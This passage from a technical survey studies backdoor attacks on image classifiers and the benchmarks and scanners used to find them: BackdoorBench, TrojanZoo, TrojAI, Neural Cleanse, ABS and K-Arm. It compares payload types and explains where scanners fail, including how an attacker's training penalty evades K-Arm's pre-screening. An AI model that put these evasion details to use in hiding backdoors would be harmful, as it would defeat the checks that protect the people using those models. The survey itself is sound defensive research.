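The payload affects activation clustering and spectral signatures by changing the share of poisoned images in each class. At a 5% poisoning ratio on CIFAR-10, the attacker poisons 2,500 of the 50,000 training images. If the attacker relabels them all as class 0, they make up about a third of the images with that label. If an all-to-all attack shifts each class by one, every label receives about 250 poisoned images, or 5% of its total, and no clean class remains for comparison.

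Wu and colleagues think a model learns a backdoor quickly because it first learns the simple rule that the trigger means the target class, and only later learns to recognise objects. All-to-all attacks have no such simple rule, because the target depends on the true class, and this is the reason for the expected effect on ABL. The explanation is incomplete even for all-to-one attacks, since Wu and colleagues found that models learned BadNets images more slowly than clean ones. They suggest that random changes to the images during training disrupt the small square trigger.

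The other four defences are fine-tuning, ANP, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation, which fine-tunes one copy of the model and uses it to correct the original. Their stated assumptions do not include a shared target, so they may cope better when the payload changes. BackdoorBench's published runs cannot show whether they do. The runs can support a claim like "ANP removed more all-to-one backdoors than fine-tuning did on this architecture", but not the same claim about backdoors in general. The comparison of K-Arm with UMD showed that changing the payload can reverse the order of two detectors.

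### TrojanZoo and other toolkits

TrojanZoo is older than BackdoorBench and tests a different set of methods, but it has the same limitation. In *TROJANZOO*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe 12 attacks and 15 defences, and report experiments with 8 of the attacks and 12 of the defences. For each attack and setting, they trained 10 backdoored models and tested each model with 100 pairs of clean and triggered images.

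Their definition of the attack allows only one target. The attacker chooses a trigger r and a model f to minimise the average of

ℓ(f(x ⊕ r), t)

over the inputs x, where x ⊕ r is the input with the trigger added, t is the target class and ℓ measures how far the model's output is from t. Since t does not depend on the class of x, this is an all-to-one payload. An all-to-all version would replace t with π(y). Pang and colleagues also define the attack success rate as the chance that a triggered input goes to class t.

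TrojanZoo classifies attacks by five choices open to the attacker, such as altering the architecture, optimising the trigger or making the backdoor survive later fine-tuning. The payload is not one of the five. The experiments study triggers in detail. For most attacks, enlarging the trigger from 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels raised the success rate by less than 10%, but making it more transparent often reduced the success rate sharply.

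The success rate of BadNets also fell with more classes, from 72.4% on CIFAR-10 to 64.5% on CIFAR-100, when the trigger was small and mostly transparent. Pang and colleagues suggest that forcing images from all the classes into one target is harder when there are more classes. The result may not carry over to source-specific backdoors, because an attack on a single source class would not face that difficulty in the same form.

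The choice of payload matters more in TrojanZoo because several of its defences look for similar signs of a backdoor. Five of the 15 inspect a finished model. Three of these (Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect and TABOR) look for an unusually small change that moves images from the other classes to one target, and a fourth, ABS, looks for neurons that strongly raise the score of one class. These four methods could all miss a source-specific backdoor for much the same reason, so agreement among them that a model is clean may not be independent confirmation.

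*BackdoorBox* (2023) presents a toolbox with more than 20 attacks and describes them by properties such as whether the trigger is invisible, sample-specific or usable in the physical world. The paper defines a backdoor as changing predictions to a target label chosen in advance. One of the listed attacks, UBW-P, does not fit this definition because it is untargeted, so triggered images should end up spread over various wrong labels. UBW-P resembles the random-label attack in BadNets' traffic-sign experiments, and is neither all-to-all nor source-specific.

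SecML-Torch, a smaller toolkit, has the same default. Its *Source code for secmlt.adv.poisoning.backdoor* describes a simple backdoor attack with a single target label, which is 0 unless the user changes it. The user can also choose which training images to poison. Poisoning only stop signs would give a basic source-specific attack, but the training set would contain no correctly labelled triggered images from other classes. The attack cannot implement an all-to-all payload because it has only one target label.

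| Toolkit | Default payload | Other payloads in the code | Other payloads in published results | Version described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorBench | All-to-one, class 0 | All-to-all and user-defined; the journal version also lists TaCT (source-specific) and Marksman (any target) | None | Journal version, August 2025; GitHub page, November 2025 |
| TrojanZoo | All-to-one | None in the paper's description | None | Paper, December 2020 |
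| BackdoorBox | All-to-one | Untargeted (UBW-P) | Not a benchmark | Paper, 2023 |
| SecML-Torch | All-to-one, class 0 | Source-specific, if the user selects the images | Not a benchmark | Online documentation, undated |

### The cost of adding a second payload

Wu and colleagues defend fixed settings in the 2022 supplement. Most attacks and defences have several parameters whose best values may differ for every dataset, architecture and opponent, so a full search would need enormous computing power. They also argue that a search could make the comparison unfair. A defender in practice does not know which attack to tune for, so a defence that works only after careful tuning should not get credit for its best result.

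This is a good reason to fix settings such as a defence's learning rate. It is a weaker reason to fix the payload, which BackdoorBench lists among the same settings but does not discuss separately. Changing the payload gives the defence a different problem, as a new dataset or poisoning ratio does, rather than tuning a method to look its best, and BackdoorBench varies both the dataset and the ratio. According to the supplement, the analysis concentrates on settings that all the methods share, and the label mapping is one of them for most attacks.

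Computing time is a more serious objection to adding a second payload if every run has to be repeated, but a useful test needs far fewer runs. In the journal version, each of the 12 attacks is run against 16 defences and once with no defence, which makes 12 × 17 = 204 runs for each combination of dataset, architecture and poisoning ratio.

| Addition | Extra runs | Increase over 11,492 |
|---|---|---|
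| One more payload in every published run | 11,492 | 100% |
| One more payload, one dataset, one architecture, one ratio | 204 | 1.8% |
| One more payload, four datasets, one architecture, one ratio | 816 | 7.1% |
| Two more payloads, four datasets, one architecture, one ratio | 1,632 | 14.2% |

The last two rows are especially relevant because the main figures in the journal version use one architecture and a 5% poisoning ratio on all four datasets. Wu and colleagues could have produced the same figures for all-to-all backdoors with 7% more runs, or for both all-to-all backdoors and a source-specific payload with 14% more. Dropping one of the five poisoning ratios would have saved about 2,300 runs, more than both additions would have required.

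Some defences take much longer than others, so the number of runs is only a rough guide to computing time, and TrojanZoo's timings are a better one. Seven of its defences work on a whole model before anyone uses it, and together they take about 7.6 hours per model. Testing one more payload with 8 attacks and 10 models per attack would mean 80 new models and about 610 hours of defence time, which is 25 days on one graphics processor or about three days on eight. One slow method, which retrains the model on deliberately disturbed images, accounts for more than 60% of the total. These figures exclude the attacker's training time, and searching every pair of classes for a source-specific backdoor would take longer still.

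This computation is a burden for a small university group, but it is modest compared with what the toolkits already use for other comparisons. Wang, Tian and colleagues ran all their multi-target experiments on a single machine with one consumer graphics card.

The better argument for keeping a default is that scores for different payloads, such as the DER, are not always comparable. The success rate of an all-to-all attack is usually close to the model's clean accuracy, and one of BackdoorBench's clean models is only 57.8% accurate on Tiny ImageNet. If an all-to-all attack succeeds that often and a defence removes it completely without reducing accuracy, the DER is (0.578 + 1) / 2, or about 0.79. The same perfect defence would score 1 against an all-to-one attack that always succeeds.

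Averaging the two scores would make defences look worse on all-to-all backdoors even when they worked perfectly. A separate table for each payload would avoid this and keep the old all-to-one results comparable with earlier work. Some cells would stay empty because attacks that never change a label are hard to adapt to all-to-all, but BackdoorBench's grid already has thousands of empty cells.

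## TrojAI: a competition that varied which classes the trigger attacks

TrojAI has varied the payload since its second round, in August 2020, when its organisers trained backdoors to affect one, two or all classes. Later rounds added models with several triggers, and triggers that work only in a certain place or colour. None of the payloads documented for its image-classification rounds is all-to-all.

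### How the competition worked

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started it in 2020. According to Reese and colleagues, the programme focused on finished models because many organisations get models from outside suppliers and cannot see the training data. NIST and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the models and the tests. IARPA funded several research teams to write scanners, and NIST ran a public leaderboard that other researchers could enter.

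Contestants uploaded their scanners as software containers. NIST ran each scanner on the hidden test models, using a machine without internet access, and posted the score. This kept contestants from examining the test models by hand. If a scanner's cross-entropy on the test set was below 0.44, NIST also ran it on the holdout models.

Of the programme's 19,264 models, 6,790 are image classifiers. The organisers made the training images by pasting invented traffic signs onto photographs of roads. For the backdoored models, they poisoned some of these images in the same way as BadNets. They trained the early models from scratch, but in later rounds they started from pretrained image networks.

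The organisers released only accurate models, setting the accuracy threshold at 99% in the first three rounds. Across all the programme's tasks, they left out more than 28,000 models that were either too inaccurate or surplus to their needs. Reese and colleagues explain that ordinary errors are easy to confuse with trojans. This is a particular problem for source-specific backdoors, because a clean model that often mistakes one sign for another behaves a little like a model with a backdoor between those two classes.

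TrojAI had five detection rounds for image classifiers. Rounds 5 to 9 used text models. A sixth set of image classifiers, from June 2024, was used to test methods for removing backdoors.

| Round | Training / test / holdout models | Triggers per backdoored model | Source classes per trigger | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, June 2020 | 1,000 / 100 / 100 | 1 | All | |
| 2, August 2020 | 1,104 / 144 / 144 | 1 | 1, 2 or all | Filter triggers, more classes and architectures |
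| 3, December 2020 | 1,008 / 288 / 288 | 1 | 1, 2 or all | Adversarial training |
| 4, February 2021 | 1,007 / 288 / 288 | 1 or 2 | 1, possibly all in some models | Conditions on place and colour |
| 11, September 2022 | 288 / 216 / 216 | 1, 2 or 4 | 1, possibly more in some models | Up to about 130 classes, condition on texture |

### Round 1: all-to-one

The organisers designed each round as an experiment, varying a few factors to see which ones made trojans hard to detect. NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* lists three factors for the first round: the network architecture, the size of the trigger (about 6% or 20% of the sign's area) and the share of poisoned images in the target class (about 10% or 50%). Every model sorted signs into five classes, and every trigger was a single-colour polygon.

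The payload is not on that list. However, *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (Sikka, Sur and colleagues, 2020), by a team at SRI International that had a contract under the programme, reports that the trigger affected all classes in Round 1. This would also fit an all-to-all payload, but the paper defines a trojan as having a single target class, and NIST measures the poisoning share within "the target class". Round 1 was therefore almost certainly all-to-one throughout, like the published runs of BackdoorBench.

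NIST plotted cross-entropy against the three factors, found no clear pattern and concluded that none of them predicted how hard a trojan was to detect. Because of a software bug, four training models and two test models were labeled "poisoned" but contained no trigger. The test set had about 50 poisoned models, so a perfect scanner would have appeared to miss 4% of them.

### Rounds 2 and 3: one, two or all classes

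For Round 2, NIST replaced all three factors with the number of classes in the model (5 to 15, or 15 to 25), the type of trigger, and the number of classes the trigger attacks (one, two or all). The trigger was either a polygon on the sign or an Instagram-style filter that changed the colours of the whole image. Architecture still varied, now across 22 networks, but NIST only recorded it and did not control it.

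Each trigger in this round had one target class, so at all three levels of the new payload factor, the model gives every attacked class the same label when the trigger is present. For example, if the attacked classes are stop signs and yield signs, the model labels both as speed-limit signs. The one-class and two-class levels are source-specific, and the third is all-to-one.

NIST does not give the number of models at each level, but the totals suggest an even split. The three factors have 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations, and both totals divide evenly by 12. Each combination would have 46 of the 552 backdoored training models and 6 of the 72 backdoored test models. *EX-RAY* (2021), a paper on telling injected backdoors from natural ones, counts 276 Round 2 models with polygon triggers. That is half of 552, which supports an even split for one of the three factors.

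If the split was even, two-thirds of the backdoors in Round 2 were source-specific. A scanner that always recognised all-to-one backdoors but could only guess on the others would have an AUROC of (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.67. It would score 1 on a benchmark with only all-to-one backdoors. The payload also mattered more than Round 1's factors had, at least for SRI's scanner. Sikka and colleagues report that its AUROC in Round 2 was 0.55 with one source class, 0.63 with two and 0.95 with all.

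The test set is small for such comparisons. An even split would put 24 backdoored test models at each level, so if a scanner detected half of them, its detection rate would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The training set would have 184 models at each level, which would reduce the standard error to under 4 points, but contestants used those models to develop their scanners.

The share of classes that a trigger attacks also depends on how many classes the model has. A trigger that attacks two classes affects half of the four non-target classes in a 5-class model, but only 2 of 24, or about 8%, in a 25-class model. A search for one trigger that works on every image should therefore come much closer to succeeding in the smaller model. NIST also controlled the total number of classes, so researchers can separate its effect from that of the number of classes attacked.

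The design leaves out payloads with more than two source classes but fewer than all of them. Of the 5,110 single-target payloads in a ten-class model, 4,650 have between three and eight source classes. Round 2 therefore cannot show whether detection improves steadily or suddenly as a trigger affects more classes.

Source-specific backdoors were also harder to search for because contestants had little time and few images. Shen and colleagues report that a scanner had 24 hours for all 144 test models in Round 2, or 10 minutes per model. A model with 25 classes has 25 possible targets but 600 pairs of source and target, so a scanner that searched every pair would have one second for each. A search of a single pair can use only images of the source class. Bajcsy and Majurski (2021), in *Baseline Pruning-Based Approach to Trojan Detection in Neural Networks*, report that each model came with 100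 clean images per class in Round 1 but only 10 or 20 in Round 2. With so few images, a search is more likely to find a small pattern that happens to work on all of them even though the model has no backdoor.

Round 3 kept this design. NIST's *image-classification-dec2020* describes one addition, adversarial training, in which the network trains partly on adversarial examples, images with small changes calculated to make it fail. The organisers used two methods of calculating the changes and three strengths, and altered either 10% or 30% of the training batches. They wanted the models to resist adversarial examples, which can fool a network that has no backdoor. If a scanner finds a patch that makes a model fail, the patch could be either a trigger or an adversarial example, and Reese and colleagues say that the difference is clearer in more resistant models.

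*Selective Amnesia* (2022), which presents a method for removing backdoors, describes some Round 3 models as having several backdoors. NIST's page describes Round 3 as having the same design as Round 2 and lists one trigger file per model, so the paper's description probably fits Round 4 better.

### Triggers on classes that they should not affect

Reese and colleagues call all-to-one triggers global and source-specific ones class-conditional. A class-conditional trigger needs extra training images. Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs, and adds only stop signs with squares, labelled as speed-limit signs, to the training data. The network could learn that a square on a stop sign means "speed limit", or that any square does. Both rules fit every training image, and the second is easier to learn because the network does not have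 to recognise the sign underneath. If the training data also contains yield signs with squares, correctly labelled, the second rule misclassifies them, so training pushes the network towards the first.

The TrojAI organisers often took this precaution, but Reese and colleagues do not say for what share of models or images, and NIST does not list it among the factors for Round 2. Some of the models with one or two source classes may therefore have triggers that also work on other classes.

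Researchers can check this for Round 3 because NIST released triggered example images from each of a model's classes, along with the model's outputs on them. If the trigger in a supposedly source-specific model also changes the model's predictions on images from most of the other classes, that model belongs with the all-to-one models in comparisons of scores by payload.

By Round 11 the organisers were using many more of these harmless triggers, which they call spurious. NIST's *image-classification-sep2022* describes two forms: a trigger in a configuration that should not work, such as the wrong place, and a trigger in the training data of a clean model. The second form makes the test fairer because a scanner has to find out whether a polygon changes the label. If only backdoored models had been trained on traffic signs with polygons, a scanner could just check whether a network had learned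 to recognise polygons.

### Several triggers in one model

In Rounds 1 to 3, one trigger and one target class describe the whole backdoor. Later models could have more triggers, and Reese and colleagues describe three arrangements:

- **One-to-one:** one trigger moves one source class to one target class.
- **A pair of one-to-one triggers:** one trigger moves class 2 to class 3, for example, and a different trigger moves class 5 to class 1.
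- **One-to-two:** two triggers share a source class but have different targets. A red polygon might move class 2 to class 3, while a blue one moves it to class 4.

A one-to-two mapping sends one source class to two target classes. The attacker needs two triggers, because the trigger determines which of the two labels the model outputs. Each trigger has its own payload map, which on its own is an ordinary source-specific payload. The two-class level in Round 2 does the reverse, sending two source classes to one target, so a single trigger is enough.

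A scanner only has to report whether a model has a backdoor, so finding either trigger in a one-to-two model is enough for a correct answer. More triggers could therefore make detection easier, although Reese and colleagues expect the extra mappings to make the triggers themselves harder to find.

Round 4 was probably the first image round with these arrangements, but the evidence is indirect. NIST's public record for the training data, *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, states only that half of the models have a trigger that causes misclassification. However, Reese and colleagues' analysis of Round 4 allows for two triggers per model, which both a pair and a one-to-two mapping require. Shen and colleagues mention both universal and label-specific backdoors in Rounds 1 to 4 without separating the rounds, so Round 4 may also have included some all-to-one models. The share of each payload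 is uncertain, and researchers who want to break down Round 4 scores by payload would need to take the shares from the files for the individual models.

Round 11 went further, with 1, 2 or 4 triggers in each backdoored model and up to about 130 classes. NIST hoped that more classes would make the models use more of their capacity. More classes also make it impractical to search every pair of source and target classes. A model with 130 classes has 16,770 such pairs, of which four one-to-one triggers would use only four. A scanner had 15 minutes per model, or about a twentieth of a second per pair.

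### Conditions on place and colour

Round 4 also introduced triggers that depend on more than the class of the image. *Selective Amnesia* describes triggers that work only at a certain location relative to the sign, and others that need the right combination of colours. Round 11 kept both and added a third condition. Reese and colleagues and NIST define them as follows:

- **Spatial:** a polygon has to be in a certain part of the image, such as the bottom left of the sign.
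- **Spectral:** the trigger has to have the right colour. For a filter trigger, this means the right filter.
- **Texture:** the trigger has to have the right surface texture.

These conditions are separate from the payload. In the notation f(T(x)) = π(y), where T adds the trigger and π is the payload, a spatial or spectral condition limits which versions of T work. A condition on the source class limits which values of y the payload π changes. An attacker can use either kind of condition without the other, or both together:

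| | Trigger works anywhere on the sign | Trigger works only at the bottom left |
|---|---|---|
| **Every class becomes "speed limit"** | All-to-one | All-to-one with a spatial condition |
| **Only stop signs become "speed limit"** | Source-specific | Source-specific with a spatial condition |

A scanner searching for a source-specific trigger will fail if it uses images of the wrong class, even if it puts the right pattern in the right place. If the backdoor is all-to-one and spatially conditional, the scanner can use images of any class, but it has to find the right part of the sign, which may be in a different part of each image. A scanner could be good at one search and bad at the other, so a good score on spatial triggers is not evidence that it can find source-specific ones.

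Descriptions of the competition sometimes don't clearly separate which classes a trigger attacks from the conditions that activate it. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), for example, says that TrojAI has universal and label-specific backdoors and that some triggers need a certain texture or location, but it doesn't specify which of these occur together or in which rounds.

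In Round 11, a trigger's location and colour could also decide the target class. NIST explains that two polygons with the same shape and colour can send one source class to two different targets, depending on where they are on the sign. The simplest way to describe this one-to-two mapping is to treat "polygon at the top" and "polygon at the bottom" as two triggers, each with its own payload.

Reese and colleagues use the word "global" in three ways. A global trigger affects every class. A "global" spectral trigger is a filter that changes the whole image, even if it affects only one class. In the object-detection rounds of August 2022 and February 2023, where models draw a box around each object in a picture and name it, a global effect changes all the boxes of one source class, while a local effect changes only the object with the trigger on it. A trigger with a "global" effect can therefore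 be source-specific in these rounds.

Object detection also allows payloads that a classifier cannot have. A trigger can make the model mislabel an object, delete its box, move the box or add a box where there is no object. In one of the programme's examples, a trigger on one zebra makes the model miss that zebra while it still finds the others in the herd. A map from true classes to predicted classes doesn't record changes to boxes, so it cannot fully describe such a payload.

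### Why none of this amounts to all-to-all

Rounds 1 to 3 rule out all-to-all backdoors because each trigger has a single target class. Later rounds have more targets, but the arrangements Reese and colleagues describe do this by adding triggers, each with its own source and target. A 130-class model with four one-to-one triggers would still have at least 126 classes that no trigger affects.

The pair of one-to-one triggers comes closest to an all-to-all attack. It would form a small part of an all-to-all map if the same trigger moved class 2 to class 3 and class 5 to class 1. But the organisers made the triggers within a model different enough for the network to distinguish them, so a scanner can find each one separately as an ordinary source-specific backdoor.

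*The TrojAI Software Framework* (Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley, 2020) describes open-source tools that researchers can use to produce their own poisoned datasets and backdoored models in large numbers. Sikka and colleagues used code that NIST provided to make 810 digit classifiers, half of them with backdoors, but chose a payload that makes the model classify triggered images from some source classes as a single target class.

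TrojAI therefore tests only one of the two assumptions behind Neural Cleanse. The models with one or two source classes in Rounds 2 and 3 break the assumption that one trigger works on every class. The assumption that few labels are targets holds in all the documented rounds. Each model has one target in the first three rounds and at most four in Round 11, where models have many more classes. A scanner could rank first on TrojAI and still fail when every label is a target, because the competition would never have tested it on such a model.

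## Neural Cleanse, ABS and K-Arm on TrojAI models with mixed payloads

Many later scanners, like Neural Cleanse, search for a small trigger, an approach known as trigger inversion. Source-specific backdoors make this much slower, because the scanner has to find the source class as well as the target. K-Arm made the search fast enough for TrojAI's time limits and reached an AUROC of about 0.9 in each of the first four rounds. But its accuracy advantage over Neural Cleanse probably comes more from fewer false alarms than from its coverage of payloads.

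### The cost of searching for each payload

A model with N classes takes N searches if the backdoor is all-to-one and N(N − 1) if it has one source class, because any of the N classes could then be the source and any of the other N − 1 the target. The gap widens quickly with the number of classes:

| Classes in the model | Searches for an all-to-one backdoor | Searches for a single source-target pair |
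|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 23 | 23 | 506 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 |

Backdoors with two source classes and one target need no extra searches, since the trigger will show up in the search for either pair.

*Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) timed Neural Cleanse's search at about nine minutes for one pair of classes on ImageNet. At that speed, searching all 999,000 pairs would take about 17 years on one machine.

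TrojAI's Round 2 allowed 24 hours for 144 models, or 600 seconds per model. For a model with 23 classes, that left 26 seconds for each all-to-one search but only 1.2 seconds for each source-target pair. Shen and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse could not finish a 23-class model from this round in 15 hours, 90 times the limit. Rounds 3 and 4 had twice as many test models and twice as much time, so the limit per model was the same.

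A scanner that ran out of time got no score regardless of its accuracy, so the leaderboard ranked scanners by what they could do in about ten minutes per model. Neural Cleanse took more than 30,000 seconds (over eight hours) per model and would have needed at least 50 days for the Round 2 test set. A company checking one downloaded model might be willing to wait that long, so a timeout on TrojAI does not show that a scanner is useless in practice.

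### Two ways to search less

To save time, Neural Cleanse proposes running each label's search for ten steps and then continuing only with the labels that have the smallest triggers. This can eliminate the true target if its trigger shrinks slowly at first. In a 14-class model from Round 2, Shen and colleagues kept the five most promising labels after ten steps and missed the true target, because its trigger was still larger than those of most other labels.

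Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) raises the activation of individual neurons while the model processes clean images, and checks whether this consistently pushes the predictions towards one label. It then searches for a trigger that strongly activates the most suspicious neurons, and reports a backdoor if the trigger causes the expected misclassification. ABS can find both all-to-one and source-specific backdoors without a separate search for every label or pair of classes.

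However, ABS depends on picking the right neurons. Shen and colleagues used the ten that most raised a label's score, but in one Round 1 model the neuron that the backdoor relied on ranked 134th, so ABS never searched for a trigger from that neuron and missed the backdoor.

### How K-Arm chooses its searches

Both shortcuts discard candidates early and never return to them. K-Arm keeps every candidate that passes a quick initial check and repeatedly chooses which one to work on next. Its name comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose which arm to pull among several slot machines with unknown payouts.

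Each arm in K-Arm is one search for a trigger. A model with N classes has N arms for all-to-one backdoors and N(N − 1) for source-target pairs, so K, the total, is N². A 23-class model has 529 arms. The search uses a mask and a pattern, as in Neural Cleanse, but K-Arm divides it into short rounds. In each round, the optimiser searches for a trigger smaller than the arm's previous one that still sends more than 99% of the images to the target. If it finds none within ten passes over the images, the round fails.

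The full procedure has five steps:

1. **Pre-screening:** remove arms that look unpromising from the model's outputs on clean images.
2. **Warm-up:** run two rounds on every remaining arm.
3. **Selection:** with probability 0.7, choose the arm with the highest score, and otherwise choose one at random.
4. **Optimisation:** run one round on the chosen arm, update its score and return to step 3.
5. **Decision:** stop when a trigger is small enough or time runs out, and report a backdoor if the smallest trigger is below a fixed size.

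The score in step 3 rewards triggers that are shrinking quickly and triggers that are already small:

score = (first size − current size) / time spent + 100,000 / current size

Shen and colleagues print the subtraction in the reverse order, but they describe this term as the rate at which the trigger shrinks, so they must have intended the order used here.

Suppose arm A's trigger has shrunk from 12,000 to 8,000 in 20 seconds, and arm B's from 5,000 to 4,800 in the same time. Arm A scores 200 for its rate of shrinkage plus 12.5 for its size, and arm B scores 10 plus 20.8, so K-Arm works on A even though its trigger is larger. If A's trigger is down to 400 after 300 seconds, the two terms are about 39 and 250, and most of the score comes from its size.

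The random choices let K-Arm return to an arm it has neglected. Shen and colleagues tracked the true target label in 100 backdoored models from each of the four rounds. After the warm-up, the true target had the smallest trigger in only 60–70% of the models, but this share eventually rose to about 90%. In the rest, it never became distinguishable from the other labels.

K-Arm also makes the decision in step 5 differently from Neural Cleanse, comparing the size of the smallest trigger with a fixed threshold (a mask sum of 300 for TrojAI models) instead of looking for an outlier among the labels. So in principle, it does not need most labels to be free of backdoors.

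### Pre-screening and its risks

The appendix to Shen and colleagues' paper gives a formula for K-Arm's expected running time without pre-screening:

expected time = 2Kt + (R − 2)t / q

Here t is the time per round and R is the number of rounds the right arm needs. The probability of choosing the right arm is q = 0.7p + 0.3/K, where p is the chance that it has the highest score.

If R is 50 and p is one half, K-Arm's warm-up on a 23-class model takes 1,058 rounds and the rest takes about 137. Finishing every arm would take 26,450 rounds, about 22 times K-Arm's total, but the warm-up accounts for almost 90% of the rounds K-Arm runs. On ImageNet, the warm-up alone would take two million rounds.

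Pre-screening uses a side effect of poisoning to reduce K before the warm-up begins. When an attacker labels triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, the model also learns a weak link between ordinary features of stop signs and the speed-limit label, so that label tends to get a fairly high score even on clean stop signs. K-Arm keeps a source-target pair if the target label's score is among the top 25% of labels on at least 90% of the source images. It keeps an all-to-one arm if the target is in the top 25% on at least 65% of images from all classes. On ImageNet, this cut the number of all-to-one arms from 1,000 to 20.

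Round 4 supplied two to five images per class, so the 90% rule required the target label to pass on every one of them. In one 19-class model from this round, pre-screening kept 13 of the 342 pairs but removed the right one, because its target label was in the top 25% on only 60% of the source images. K-Arm could then no longer find the trigger and reported the model as clean.

Attackers can also exploit the rule. Shen and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with a penalty that kept the target label's score low on clean images. As they strengthened the penalty, K-Arm's detection rate fell from 100% to 70% and then 40%. The models' ordinary accuracy also fell, from 80% to 71.4% and then 65.5%, which is low enough for a buyer to notice.

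### Telling triggers from natural features

Searches over pairs of classes find many small triggers that no attacker planted. In a clean Round 4 model, for example, K-Arm found a small pattern that made the model classify one traffic sign as a similar-looking one. The pattern resembled the symbol in the middle of the second sign.

K-Arm's symmetry test assumes that natural features work in both directions. If a small change turns sign A into sign B, a similarly small change should turn B into A. A backdoor normally works in only one direction, so the reverse trigger should be much larger. For each pair, K-Arm therefore also searches in the reverse direction and divides the original score by the reverse score. A high ratio suggests a real backdoor. K-Arm uses this test only for pairs, because Shen and colleagues found that natural features rarely cause confusion in all-to-one searches.

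The test fails if an attacker picks two classes that already look alike. In one Round 2 model, the source and target signs differed only in their central symbol. The triggers in the two directions shrank at the same pace, so K-Arm spent most of its rounds on a different pair, and Shen and colleagues reported that it missed the backdoor. A payload that swapped two classes should cause the same problem, since its trigger would work in both directions. Random all-to-all payloads can contain such swaps.

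Natural features can also act as triggers between dissimilar classes. Tao and colleagues found a pattern of 822 pixels that made an ordinary ImageNet model classify 70% of the validation images of loggerhead turtles as kangaroos. This weakens the explanation that natural triggers come from similarity between classes, but it does not refute the symmetry test, which requires a comparison with the reverse direction.

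### Results on the first four rounds

Shen and colleagues compared the scanners on TrojAI's public training models. This was reasonable because K-Arm does not learn from labelled models, although they used 40 Round 2 models to examine its settings. They excluded models with filter triggers, which some of the other scanners could not handle, leaving 3,231 models.

According to the appendix by Shen and colleagues, Round 1 had only all-to-one backdoors, Rounds 2 and 3 had both all-to-one and source-specific backdoors, and Round 4 had only source-specific ones.

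The table below gives accuracy, with AUROC in brackets. The last column gives the average time per model in Round 2. DLTND is a detector based on adversarial examples.

| Scanner | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Seconds, Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72% (0.73) | – | – | – | over 30,000 |
| Neural Cleanse, early selection | 71% (0.72) | 51% (0.54) | 58% (0.61) | 55% (0.55) | 3,708 |
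| ABS | 67% (0.70) | 62% (0.57) | 71% (0.56) | 79% (0.55) | 1,527 |
| TABOR | 80% (0.81) | 55% (0.59) | 60% (0.57) | 60% (0.55) | over 32,000 |
| DLTND | 85% (0.86) | 60% (0.62) | 65% (0.61) | 65% (0.64) | over 26,000 |
| K-Arm | 90% (0.90) | 76% (0.77) | 79% (0.80) | 82% (0.81) | 1,957 |
| K-Arm, pre-screening | – | 75% (0.76) | 79% (0.80) | 80% (0.79) | 141 |
| K-Arm, pre-screening and symmetry test | – | 89% (0.89) | 91% (0.91) | 89% (0.89) | 341 |

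Accuracy overstates how well the detectors performed after Round 1, because most of the models were clean. Without the filter triggers, Round 2 had 552 clean models and 276 backdoored ones, so calling every model clean would have given 67% accuracy. If Round 3 had the same split between polygons and filters as Round 2, the total of 3,231 models implies that about 78% of the Round 4 models were clean. ABS's 79% accuracy in Round 4 is therefore close to what it would have scored by never reporting a backdoor, and its AUROC of 0.55 is close to chance. K-Arm's AUROC of 0.89 shows that it could separate clean models from backdoored ones.

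The official leaderboard used hidden models and included filter triggers. K-Arm's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.91 in all four rounds, and it ranked first in Rounds 1 and 3 and second in Rounds 2 and 4. In Round 2 it had a slightly higher AUROC than the winner (0.90 against 0.89) but a worse cross-entropy (0.35 against 0.32). Neural Cleanse timed out in every round, even though it averaged 624 seconds on the Round 1 training models, below that round's limit of 864.

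### How much of the gain comes from handling payloads

Shen and colleagues give averages over Rounds 2 to 4 for each version of K-Arm and for Neural Cleanse:

| Scanner | Accuracy | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57% | 32,000 |
| K-Arm | 79% | 1,773 |
| K-Arm, pre-screening | 78% | 138 |
| K-Arm, pre-screening and symmetry test | 89% | 278 |

K-Arm is faster because it handles the payload more efficiently. Its method of choosing arms made the scan 18 times faster, and pre-screening made it almost 13 times faster again. Without these speedups, a scanner that covered source-specific backdoors would not have met the time limit.

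The accuracy gains are harder to explain. K-Arm without its additions beat Neural Cleanse by 22 points in these rounds, but it had already led by 18 points in Round 1, where every backdoor was all-to-one. Most of the advantage therefore predates source-specific payloads. Shen and colleagues argue that Neural Cleanse does worse partly because optimising every clean label thoroughly produces small natural triggers that look like backdoors. K-Arm soon does little optimisation on most of these labels. Its fixed threshold may also help in Round 1, since Neural Cleanse's outlier test has few labels to compare when a model has only five classes.

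The symmetry test added another 11 points, clearly by rejecting natural features. EX-RAY, a similar filter used with other scanners, compares a recovered trigger with the natural differences between two classes. Reese and colleagues report that it improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and of ABS by 17–41%. They credit K-Arm mainly with saving time and say it can "slightly improve accuracy" over these two scanners.

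But the two sources of improvement are connected. Natural features become a serious problem when a scanner searches pairs of classes, which it does only to cover source-specific backdoors, so a scanner for all-to-one backdoors would gain much less from a symmetry test.

Tao, Shen and their coauthors replaced the optimiser in K-Arm with one that finds much smaller triggers, but they report only a 2% improvement in accuracy on 300 models from Rounds 2 to 4. The remaining errors probably have more to do with which pairs K-Arm examines and which triggers it rejects than with the optimiser.

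Shen and colleagues do not report their Round 2 and 3 results separately for each payload, so a high overall score could hide weak detection of one of them. Round 4 is better evidence because all its backdoors were source-specific, and K-Arm's AUROC there was almost the same as in Round 1.

### ImageNet results by payload

Shen and colleagues tested the payloads separately on ImageNet, using six models with source-specific backdoors and seven with all-to-one backdoors, each time alongside seven clean models.

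| Scanner | Source-specific: accuracy | Source-specific: seconds | All-to-one: accuracy | All-to-one: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
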